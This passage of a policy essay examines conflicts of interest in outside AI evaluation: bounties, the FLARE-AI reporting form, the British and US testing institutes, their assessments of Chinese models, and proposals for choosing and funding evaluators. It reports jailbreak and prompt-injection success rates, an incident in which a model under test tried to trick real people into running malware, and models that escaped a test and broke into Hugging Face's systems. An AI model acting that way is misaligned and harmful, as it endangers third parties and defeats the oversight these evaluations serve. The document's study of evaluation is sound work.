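A jailbreak found in one company's model may also work on its competitors' models, but a bounty encourages the hunter to tell only the company that pays. In their 2026 survey of reporting channels, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports to each other. A researcher who wants to warn everyone has to fill in a separate form for each organisation, and the forms range from 7 to 53 fields.

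FLARE-AI, the reporting system they built after consulting 49 experts, replaces these with one form of up to 30 questions, six of them compulsory. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to submit as evidence. They can then download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once. Reporters can stay anonymous, and the system doesn't have to keep a copy of the report.

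Sending copies of a report to outsiders makes it harder for a developer to suppress, but it can conflict with a bounty's terms. A hunter who reported a flaw in Anthropic's systems to a public database before getting Anthropic's written confirmation would break its policy, and might lose the payment and legal protection. Anthropic does allow hunters to report similar flaws to other companies.

FLARE-AI makes flaws easier to report but doesn't reward people for reporting them. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or gets flaws fixed sooner.

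## Government institutes as evaluators

Taxpayers pay government testers the same salary whether or not they find a flaw, so the testers don't depend on bounties or developers' fees. Britain set up AISI after the first international AI safety summit in 2023. It tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and risk of misuse, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce.

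Neither institute has to please a developer to keep operating, but both answer to politicians, who set their tasks and choose their leaders. In early 2026 the Commerce Department had reportedly selected Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, but changed its mind while Burns was going through onboarding. It reportedly then chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) relayed. A director whose job depends on the department has reason to consider how it will react to a finding.

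CAISI's tasks also create competing incentives, because it tests American companies' products, works with those companies, and reports on their foreign competitors. It is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, and it describes itself as a key part of NIST's efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

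### How politics could change a finding

A national-security mandate narrows the range of failures an institute looks for. When the British government renamed AISI in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. CAISI's tasks include looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI, but its published list does not include looking for American political influence in American AI. Its testers could honestly complete every task on that list without learning whether a US model repeats the US government's version of events.

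Support for domestic industry and competition with other countries both give a government institute reasons to report harsh findings about foreign models. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese AI models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American networks had to remove at great expense, and recommends building an American alternative. It also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect, so a good result from CAISI might not reassure readers in Congress.

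Fear of blame encourages warnings too. If an institute clears a model that later helps someone attack a power grid, the public will ask why it missed the danger. A false alarm also has a cost, because it angers the developer and anyone who wanted the model to succeed. An institute that weighed only these two costs would warn when:

Chance that the danger is real > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + blame for a missed danger)

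Suppose a government institute rates the blame for missing a real danger as a harm to itself of 9 units. It rates a false alarm about a foreign competitor as a harm of 1, so it warns whenever the chance of real danger is above 10%. It rates a false alarm about a leading domestic company as a harm of 6, so it warns only above 40%. If its tests suggested a 25% chance in both cases, it would warn about the foreign model and stay quiet about the domestic one, without publishing anything false.

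Like METR, both institutes need developers' consent to test closed models before release. They don't need consent for most of the Chinese models they test, because the weights are public. This gives them another reason to be more careful about offending American developers than Chinese ones.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI published its first major evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, included private ones that CAISI built with academics and other federal agencies.

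When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Run as an agent, R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow hostile instructions hidden in the material it was given. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American reference models. The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every test of ability.

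In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The full report was more cautious. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes a disclaimer in which CAISI said that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model". CAISI added that its measurements had known methodological limitations. The announcement did not include the disclaimer.

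CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but it based this on a single comparison, in which one American model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. MeriTalk then reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more, which understates the gap. If GPT-5 mini costs $65 for work that costs $100 on DeepSeek, DeepSeek is about 54% more expensive.

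In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes uncensored AI models, so he has an interest in defending open ones. He objected that CAISI blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China, and its downloadable models, which can run on a private computer without sending anything. He also criticised CAISI for using private benchmarks, which outsiders can't repeat, and for not testing American models for American bias.

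Hartford's objection about baselines is partly right. He wrote that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models such as Llama and Mistral, but it had included one such model, gpt-oss. In scores that CAISI (2025) published in December, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on the six benchmarks covering software, science, general knowledge and mathematics, and lost on the two cyber benchmarks. Lutnick's claim that "American AI dominates" fairly described GPT-5's results, but not those of gpt-oss, the American model most like DeepSeek's.

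Other testers have confirmed that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak. The Cisco test described earlier also suggests this, although GPT-4o did only somewhat better in it. Pelrine reports that FAR.AI later used three simple kinds of attack on DeepSeek V4 Pro and succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every area it tested. FAR.AI used DeepSeek's own online service, which matters because CAISI has run Chinese models on its own servers and warned that the companies' services might give different results, especially on safety. The finding that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak is therefore well supported, but how far DeepSeek trails American models depends on which American models the tester picks.

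### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's later reports use calmer language, and some of their findings would have been unwelcome to an administration that wanted American AI to look dominant. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) found that the model cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI also explained that it chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model that was neither much weaker on public tests nor much more expensive per token.

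The main finding was that V4 Pro lagged about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. To measure ability, CAISI treated models as students and tasks as exam questions, and fitted this equation to the results:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

It then converted ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solved half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

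CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It still had to decide how to weight them, and it gave five areas of ability equal weight. A simple average of its published scores shows how much the weighting can affect the overall result.

| Area | Benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1 | 32% | 46% |
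| Software | 2 | 59% | 69.5% |
| Science | 2 | 82% | 81.5% |
| Abstract reasoning | 1 | 46% | 63% |
| Mathematics | 3 | 96.3% | 93.7% |
| Average if each area counts equally | | 63.1% | 70.7% |
| Average if each benchmark counts equally | | 72.1% | 76.9% |

The gap is 7.7 points if each area is weighted equally and 4.8 points if each benchmark is. CAISI weighted the areas equally, which is reasonable because three similar mathematics tests shouldn't count three times as much as one test of reasoning. But CAISI had developed two of the three benchmarks on which DeepSeek did worst, and one of those two is secret. Keeping it secret prevents developers from training their models on the answers, but it also means outsiders can't check whether the test is fair.

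Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of AI ability, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. This supports the existence of a lag, but it is not a direct check on CAISI's eight-month estimate, because Epoch compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese with American ones, and averaged over several releases. The difference between the two estimates suggests that the length of the lag depends heavily on the method.

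CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) called the Chinese model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks CAISI tried on it worked. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had recommended, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. A tester who wanted to embarrass Z.ai could have left the prompt out, much as a drug company can choose a bad dose for a competitor's product. CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did, and never refused to help develop code that exploits a software flaw.

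The set-up of this assessment still favored American models. CAISI turned off the closed American models' outer safeguards when it measured ability, so that refusals would not lower their scores, and turned them on when it measured safety. Each choice makes sense, and CAISI explained both, but the public can't use a product that has both those ability scores and those safeguards. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without any outer safeguards, as someone who downloaded it might run it.

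Wording can also bias a report whose numbers are accurate. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi scored 50.5% on one cyber benchmark, up from DeepSeek's 36.7%, and both models scored 40% on the other. Kimi also beat every American model in CAISI's table on one of the two mathematics tests, but CAISI did not list this result among its key findings.

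### Named Chinese models and unnamed American ones

Later in July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a test of exploit development, the most serious outcome was gaining the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the leading models did so on about half of the 41 tasks.

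Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on that test, while "unnamed" American models averaged 76.2%. CAISI had named the American models in its GLM-5.2 report two weeks earlier. It may have had a good reason to stop naming them, because a ranking of the best hacking models could also guide criminals. But readers could then connect Kimi K3's weaknesses to a company, but not the American models' dangerous abilities.

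The institutes also treated safeguards unevenly. They reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They had turned off the American models' outer safeguards for the same tests, so the assessment could not show whether the American products on sale would have refused. They disclosed this, but a reader could easily conclude that the American models' safeguards had been tested and had worked.

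Britain's AISI has less reason than an American institute to promote American AI, so its involvement makes deliberate favouritism towards US companies less likely. But it is not fully independent, because it needs access from those companies and the goodwill of the US government.

### Six hours to break GPT-5.5

AISI has published unwelcome findings about named American models. In April 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks. OpenAI was about to release a version of the model to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests from unvetted users. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours.

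OpenAI then changed the safeguards. According to Transformer, the company said it had addressed the problem and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. AISI could not properly run the tests that would have shown whether the final version worked.

AISI's finding therefore became public, but it applied to a version that OpenAI no longer planned to sell. For the version on sale, readers had to rely on OpenAI and testers it had chosen. Those testers may have been right, but a list of verified jailbreaks covers only attacks that somebody has already found, and AISI had just shown that a skilled team could find a new one in less than a day. FAR.AI later reported that the safeguards of the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, held against its attacks. That result is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's methods, but it does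 not establish whether the testers were right about GPT-5.5.

Transformer objects that AISI could not check the final product and that OpenAI had no duty to act on AISI's findings. It does not accuse AISI of leniency. Even an honest institute in that position can lend a launch more credibility than it deserves, because customers may remember that a government tested the model but not which version it tested.

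In August, AISI disclosed an incident that reflected badly on both itself and a developer. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cyber test, and the model tried to trick real people into approving and running malware in real open-source software, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*. AISI asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", but also said the behaviour was more severe than it had anticipated. AISI might have urged caution out of scientific care, a wish to stay on good terms with Anthropic, or embarrassment about how it had set up the test. Its decision to publish the incident is evidence against heavy suppression.

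### The models that AISI did not get

A month later, AISI began to lose access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, which raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced AI. Anthropic was still open to some outside testing, and on the same day it promised wide-ranging access to another institute, which had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI.

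On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior official's reason, as Kelly relayed, was that "they're American companies", and the official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, says the White House made the request because it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

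That reason has some merit. A model that finds software flaws gives whoever has it first a head start, and a government might want to repair its own systems before anyone else, even an ally, sees the model. President Trump's remarks suggest a broader motive. According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), he had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

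Neither company answered Kelly's questions before publication, so the reasons on record come from officials. Kommersant, citing Politico, reports that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 after the request. If this was the model in Semafor's story, Anthropic must have held it back before the request became public, which fits the official's claim of a standing policy. Anthropic may also have been glad to avoid an institute that had just published a report of an embarrassing incident involving its previous model, but there is no direct evidence of that, and the request also covered OpenAI.

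On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again give AISI early access to their models, though they are not obliged to. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government was meanwhile preparing to call for tougher AI security measures and international regulation. AISI has also learned that a foreign government can cut off its access within weeks, so it has a reason to avoid offending the US government as well as the developers.

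### The unpublished American framework

The US government tests American models before release under rules that the public can't read. The White House finished a "voluntary" testing framework in the summer of 2026, following an executive order in June, and showed it only to a few AI companies. Outsiders know about it only through press reports, which Transformer summarised. The framework applies to models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks", but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials can therefore decide case by case which models to test, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat a favoured company more gently.

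The reported timing could also weaken the tests. The framework encourages companies to share a model only when it is "as close to public release as possible", and after sharing it, their own employees may no longer use it. A late start leaves testers little time to find flaws and the developer little time to fix them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed out that companies might respond by using earlier and less safe versions internally.

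Open-weight models were reportedly exempt, although a day later another report said the administration was considering including them. An exemption would widen the gap between what the public learns about Chinese open-weight models and what it learns about closed American ones. CAISI publishes detailed evaluations of the Chinese models after their release, while a closed American model goes through a private process first. If the government finds a serious flaw during that process and the developer fixes it, there may be no public record of the flaw.

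Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both objected to the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank sceptical of regulation, accepted that the government might have good reason to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the secrecy a "dangerous mistake". The Foundation for American Innovation filed freedom-of-information requests, and a group of Democratic senators demanded access. In September, organisations from the left and right signed a letter asking for publication.

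Semafor reported on 9 September that the administration had declined to make the framework public. While the framework stays secret and the US government publishes nothing about a new American model, outsiders cannot tell whether government testers found the model safe, found a flaw and did not disclose it, or never received the model.

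## Rules on who chooses, pays and protects the evaluator

Clients, donors, rivals and governments can all give an evaluator a reason to bias its findings, and rules can remove some of those reasons. The earlier example of a paid evaluator shows the effect of rules on who chooses and pays the evaluator. In that example, a mild report raised the chance of another contract, worth $1 million in profit, from 50% to 80%, and carried an expected penalty of $100,000. Suppose the developer also offers a $50,000 bonus if its model passes.

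| Arrangement | Extra fee | Value of the better chance of a contract | Expected penalty | Gain from a mild report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the evaluator and pays a bonus for a pass | $50,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Developer chooses and pays a fixed fee | 0 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| A common fund pays a fixed fee, but the developer chooses | 0 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
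| An administrator picks one of five evaluators at random | 0 | 0 | $100,000 | −$100,000 |
| The same, but the developer may reject one of the five | 0 | $250,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |

In the last row, the developer always rejects the harshest of the five evaluators, so that evaluator has no chance of the next contract and the other four have a 25% chance each. Letting the developer reject one evaluator therefore restores most of the temptation to soften findings.

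### Who chooses the evaluator

Under third-party assignment, a body that neither side controls keeps a list of qualified evaluators and decides which one tests which developer. The developer can no longer choose a lenient evaluator, so evaluators can't win repeat business by being lenient. A developer could still lobby over who gets onto the list, or reject evaluators on security grounds. The list may also be short. Kalkar and colleagues propose approving evaluators only for particular kinds of work, so that a specialist in classroom tutors doesn't end up testing for hacking, but this would leave fewer evaluators available for each test.

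Rotation replaces the evaluator, or the people leading its work, after a fixed time. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the partner in charge of a company's audit to step down after five years but lets the same firm continue. Rotation mainly corrects judgements of severity. A new team did not approve last year's borderline case, so it can object to a similar one this year without admitting a mistake. The developer can get round the rule by choosing a friendly successor, and each new team lacks its predecessor's knowledge of the developer's systems.

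### Who pays

If the fee is fixed in advance, an evaluator earns no more for passing a model. OpenAI's terms already require this, as do those of SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money from others, and discloses the arrangement in its public reports. A developer can still offer too little to pay for thorough work, as factories in Gujarat did when they hired pollution auditors.

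With pooled funding, an evaluator's income no longer depends directly on one developer's payment. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many evaluators are small and can come to rely on regular contracts from a single company. A pool helps such evaluators only if that company can't decide whether they get the work.

Voluntary funding can also run out. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, is funded through a trust that also holds the board members' contracts. Meta put $130 million into the trust to cover six years. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take that money back, but the board needs further payments from Meta to continue.

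A levy solves this by making payment compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues, who describe the trust, also point to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the work of US auditors and is funded by fees that companies must pay by law. This is a good precedent for collecting money but not for assigning evaluators, because companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Drug companies also pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, but those fund reviews by the government agency itself. Neither precedent combines a compulsory fund with private evaluators assigned by someone other than the company. The Gujarat experiment came closer, on a small scale and for two years.

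### Jobs and other business

A cooling-off period stops people from moving between an evaluator and a developer for a set time. A tester's hope of a job with the developer can affect how severely they rate a flaw, and a cooling-off period weakens that hope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends one for moves in both directions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests cooling-off clauses to protect trade secrets. A clause written only for that purpose might ban evaluators from joining a rival of the company they test but let that company hire them.

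A rule about employment may also not cover consulting work or talks about a future job. Kalkar and colleagues say that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff. A strict rule, such as a ban of several years, would therefore exclude many qualified people.

Limits on other paid work address the conflict of interest that consulting created for accountants. Sarbanes-Oxley bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the developers they test. An evaluator that sells repairs might exaggerate flaws to win that work, while one with a large consulting contract might play them down to keep it. A developer could evade the limit by giving the contract to the evaluator's parent or sister firm, unless the rule covers the evaluator's whole corporate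 group.

### Publication and the next invitation

A contractual right to publish raises the chance that a reported flaw becomes public, which is the last factor in the earlier formula. The developer usually gets time to mark confidential material before publication. It can abuse that step by marking too much or by delaying until a newer model has replaced the one in the report. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, so that the developer's summary isn't the only account.

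A mandatory redaction note lets readers know that something is missing and whether it affects the conclusions, as METR's note did in November. But a note can't restore the evidence, and readers get no note when a developer blocks the whole report. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing and that an oversight body review the information the evaluators request, so someone outside the company would know that an assessment had begun.

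Under guaranteed future access, the developer promises the evaluator access for a set period or number of models, whatever the evaluator finds. The evaluator then need not fear that a harsh report will be its last. A developer could still keep this promise while answering questions slowly or granting access only a few days before release. Charnock and colleagues would require the developer to give a specific reason for each refusal. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes to an arbitrator with binding powers. They would also let an evaluator conclude that it had too little evidence, so that a company could not pass by withholding information.

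### AEF-1 and the September conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum put some of these rules into AEF-1, its first set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. The Forum published the standard on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Evaluators helped write this standard for their own independence. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, SecureBio helped develop the standard, and METR staff contributed to it, as METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) notes.

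SecureBio groups its requirements under access and resources, conflicts of interest, freedom of analysis, openness about methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. To meet them, it asks for versions of a model without safety filters and says publicly if its access was too limited. It chooses its own methods and controls the wording of its reports. Developers may point out confidential business information before publication but may not remove a result because it is unfavourable.

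AEF-1 also includes a checklist for evaluators to disclose their ties. These rules can improve a test that a developer has agreed to, but they don't change which evaluators the developer invites.

On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum followed with *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter that sets out five conditions and had more than 100 signatures at publication.

| Condition | What it requires | Remaining gap |
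|---|---|---|
| Independence | Evaluators keep full editorial control. Leading AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and pay nothing that depends on findings | The letter gives no figure for "significant" |
| Differing views | Developers admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree | A developer could choose several that think alike |
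| Transparency | Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the board. Redaction has a time limit and a short list of permitted grounds | Intellectual property is one of the grounds and can cover much of the evidence |
| Protection from retaliation | Evaluators have reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering finding | The letter doesn't expressly mention losing the next invitation |
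| Access | Evaluators see what senior staff doing similar risk assessments see, and can question staff one to one | Exceptions protect data belonging to customers and other third parties |

Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture on the day the letter appeared. Accenture's other business with Anthropic would make the first condition hard to meet. The letter endorses AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms, but says such conditions need to be increasingly standardised and enforced. Until somebody enforces them, a developer can ignore them and face only some criticism.

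### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's funding in November, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. He answered on 3 December with a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), in which he imagines a man who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluator. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. While the man is testing the company's model, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

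The checklist's employment question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month, just finished consulting for it or is discussing a job there can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman found cases where the checklist did not show an evaluator's ties to the company being assessed. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic had been in talks with the company about a job, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures of the talks, so they do not seem to have been secret, but readers depended on METR to volunteer them. In another case, Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which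 covered OpenAI. That report's checklist omits his recent job.

AEF-1 says that the developer under test must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Bak-Coleman objects that this would let OpenAI control an evaluator that tests Anthropic, or Anthropic control one that tests OpenAI. The standard would still require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for medical guidelines. Someone with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the relevant recommendations.

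Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic has only a small shareholding, Goodfire would have a much weaker motive to bias its findings than a rival that tests a competitor directly.

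He also objects that AEF-1 can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. No disclosure rule can, because an evaluator that declares it hopes to be invited back still has that hope when it writes the report. The September letter goes further by calling for protection from retaliation, but only a binding promise of access would remove the problem.

His last objection is that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The Forum could add a question about major donors' known holdings, though a donor who invests through private funds might not reveal them.

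AEF-1 includes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover every tie in Bak-Coleman's story. But an evaluator that underestimates its own bias, as the agents in the valuation experiment did, may not think a recent job is relevant unless a form has a question about it. Bak-Coleman's cases show that the checklist has gaps, but not that any of these ties changed a finding.

### Three designs for outside evaluation

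Brundage and colleagues propose a profession of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, who would use secret information to verify developers' safety claims. They define four levels of audit by how much confidence each justifies. The lowest matches the best current practice, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many of the paper's contributors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from a market for audits.

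Charnock and colleagues focus on what evaluators can see once they are inside a company. METR and the research organisation Redwood spent six days at OpenAI in summer 2026 investigating how its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes. Charnock and colleagues therefore want assessments to be continuous and evaluators to have the same access as employees who do comparable work.

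Kalkar and colleagues put more weight on who holds the money. They compare developers that choose their own evaluators to banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Under their plan, companies pay a compulsory fee, and a separate administrator selects, assigns and pays the evaluator. Neither companies nor evaluators help govern the administrator. Part of the money is set aside for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto.

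| | Frontier AI Auditing | Embedded Assessments | Independent verification organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Standard terms should prevent shopping for a favourable auditor | Developers host evaluators on terms agreed in advance | Fund administrator |
| Who pays | Asks for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company under audit | Main recommendations set no payment rule | Companies, through a compulsory fund |
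| What the public sees | Summary or redacted report | Detailed report at least every quarter, with a note on whether redactions matter | Structured statement of the result, scope and limits, plus anonymous findings across many tests |
| Who sees more | Board, executives and sometimes regulators | Board or another oversight body, for serious or unresolved concerns | The company and an oversight body get everything, and a regulator or court if the company must correct something |

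Kalkar and colleagues' proposal offers the strongest protection against developers shopping for lenient evaluators, but it would show readers less of each evaluation than Charnock and colleagues' quarterly reports. The two proposals could be combined if an administrator chose an embedded evaluator that then published detailed reports. The administrator would need a new law and institutions that mostly don't exist yet, whereas developers could start hosting evaluators immediately. Kalkar and colleagues worry that this head start will make evaluation on developers' terms seem normal.

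A developer can still influence what an evaluator tests, even when somebody else chooses the evaluator. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. This gives both sides something definite to argue about, but narrow claims would lead to a narrow test. Brundage and colleagues address this by letting auditors set their own criteria.

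### Buying a model without telling its maker

Consumer testing bodies don't need the maker's consent to test a product. Consumer Reports in the United States and Stiftung Warentest in Germany buy products as ordinary customers would, without identifying themselves. The maker therefore can't supply an unusually good sample or withdraw access after a bad review.

An AI evaluator can do the same with any model on sale. It can use an ordinary account to look for jailbreaks, false answers, stereotypes and leaks, and repeat the tests each month to see whether the product has changed. If the developer has released the model's weights, the evaluator can also run the model on its own computers and train away its safeguards.

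| Test | Hosted model, bought anonymously | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the version available to customers | Yes, until the developer notices | Yes |
| Abilities without safeguards | No, unless a jailbreak works | Yes |
| Full reasoning | Usually not | Yes, if the model writes it out |
| A model before release | No | No |
| How the developer's staff use and monitor its models | No | No |

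Unlike a toaster, a hosted model stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can see the prompts, recognise a burst of attacks, and close the account or give it stricter safeguards than other customers get. The developer's terms may also forbid the test, and a safe harbour would help with that. Evaluators could spread their work over several accounts, but identity checks make this harder, and developers reserve some versions for customers they have vetted. Anonymous purchase therefore suits tests for consumer harms better than tests for the most dangerous abilities, which matter most before release.

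An evaluation can hide the questions from the developer instead of hiding the tester. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) discusses double-blind evaluation in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer where the machine's owner can neither read the data nor swap the program. This would keep the model hidden from the evaluator and the test hidden from the developer. It is difficult because the developer has to add code to run the model, the evaluator has to add code to grade the answers, and neither wants to show its code to the other. An enclave could hold an unreleased model, but only if the developer agreed to put it there.

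### What developers have to do now

The nearest deadline, 31 December 2026, comes from a voluntary promise. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by that date, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promise implements the White House Accord of September. Anthropic's wording of the pledge covers "auditors or evaluators", so a company might comply by hiring a firm to review its internal procedures without having anyone red-team a model. Mowshowitz says OpenAI presents its November agreements with four assessors as meeting its commitments under the Accord, and he finds that claim plausible.

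Illinois has gone further with a law, SB 315, which from 2028 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). Kalkar and colleagues add that auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. If the developer pays the auditor it retains, financial independence can't mean taking no money from the developer, so it presumably means having no other financial ties to it. An auditor checking compliance may also find that a developer kept its promises without assessing whether they were strict enough.

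Companies that have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on what "qualified" and "independent" should mean.

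The Commission may also test models itself. Future of Life Institute (2026) describes draft rules that would let the Commission demand a model's weights, access to the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. Under those powers, the Commission could evaluate a model without an invitation from the company.

Under two proposals in the US Congress, licensed organisations would assess leading AI developers twice a year for catastrophic risks. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would make CAISI mainly responsible for the licensing, while the FRONTIER AI Act would give that job to the Commerce Department. In December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described two more proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI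 Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the four proposals is law.

| Measure | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company | The company | Depends on the contract; OpenAI's assessors may publish after redaction |
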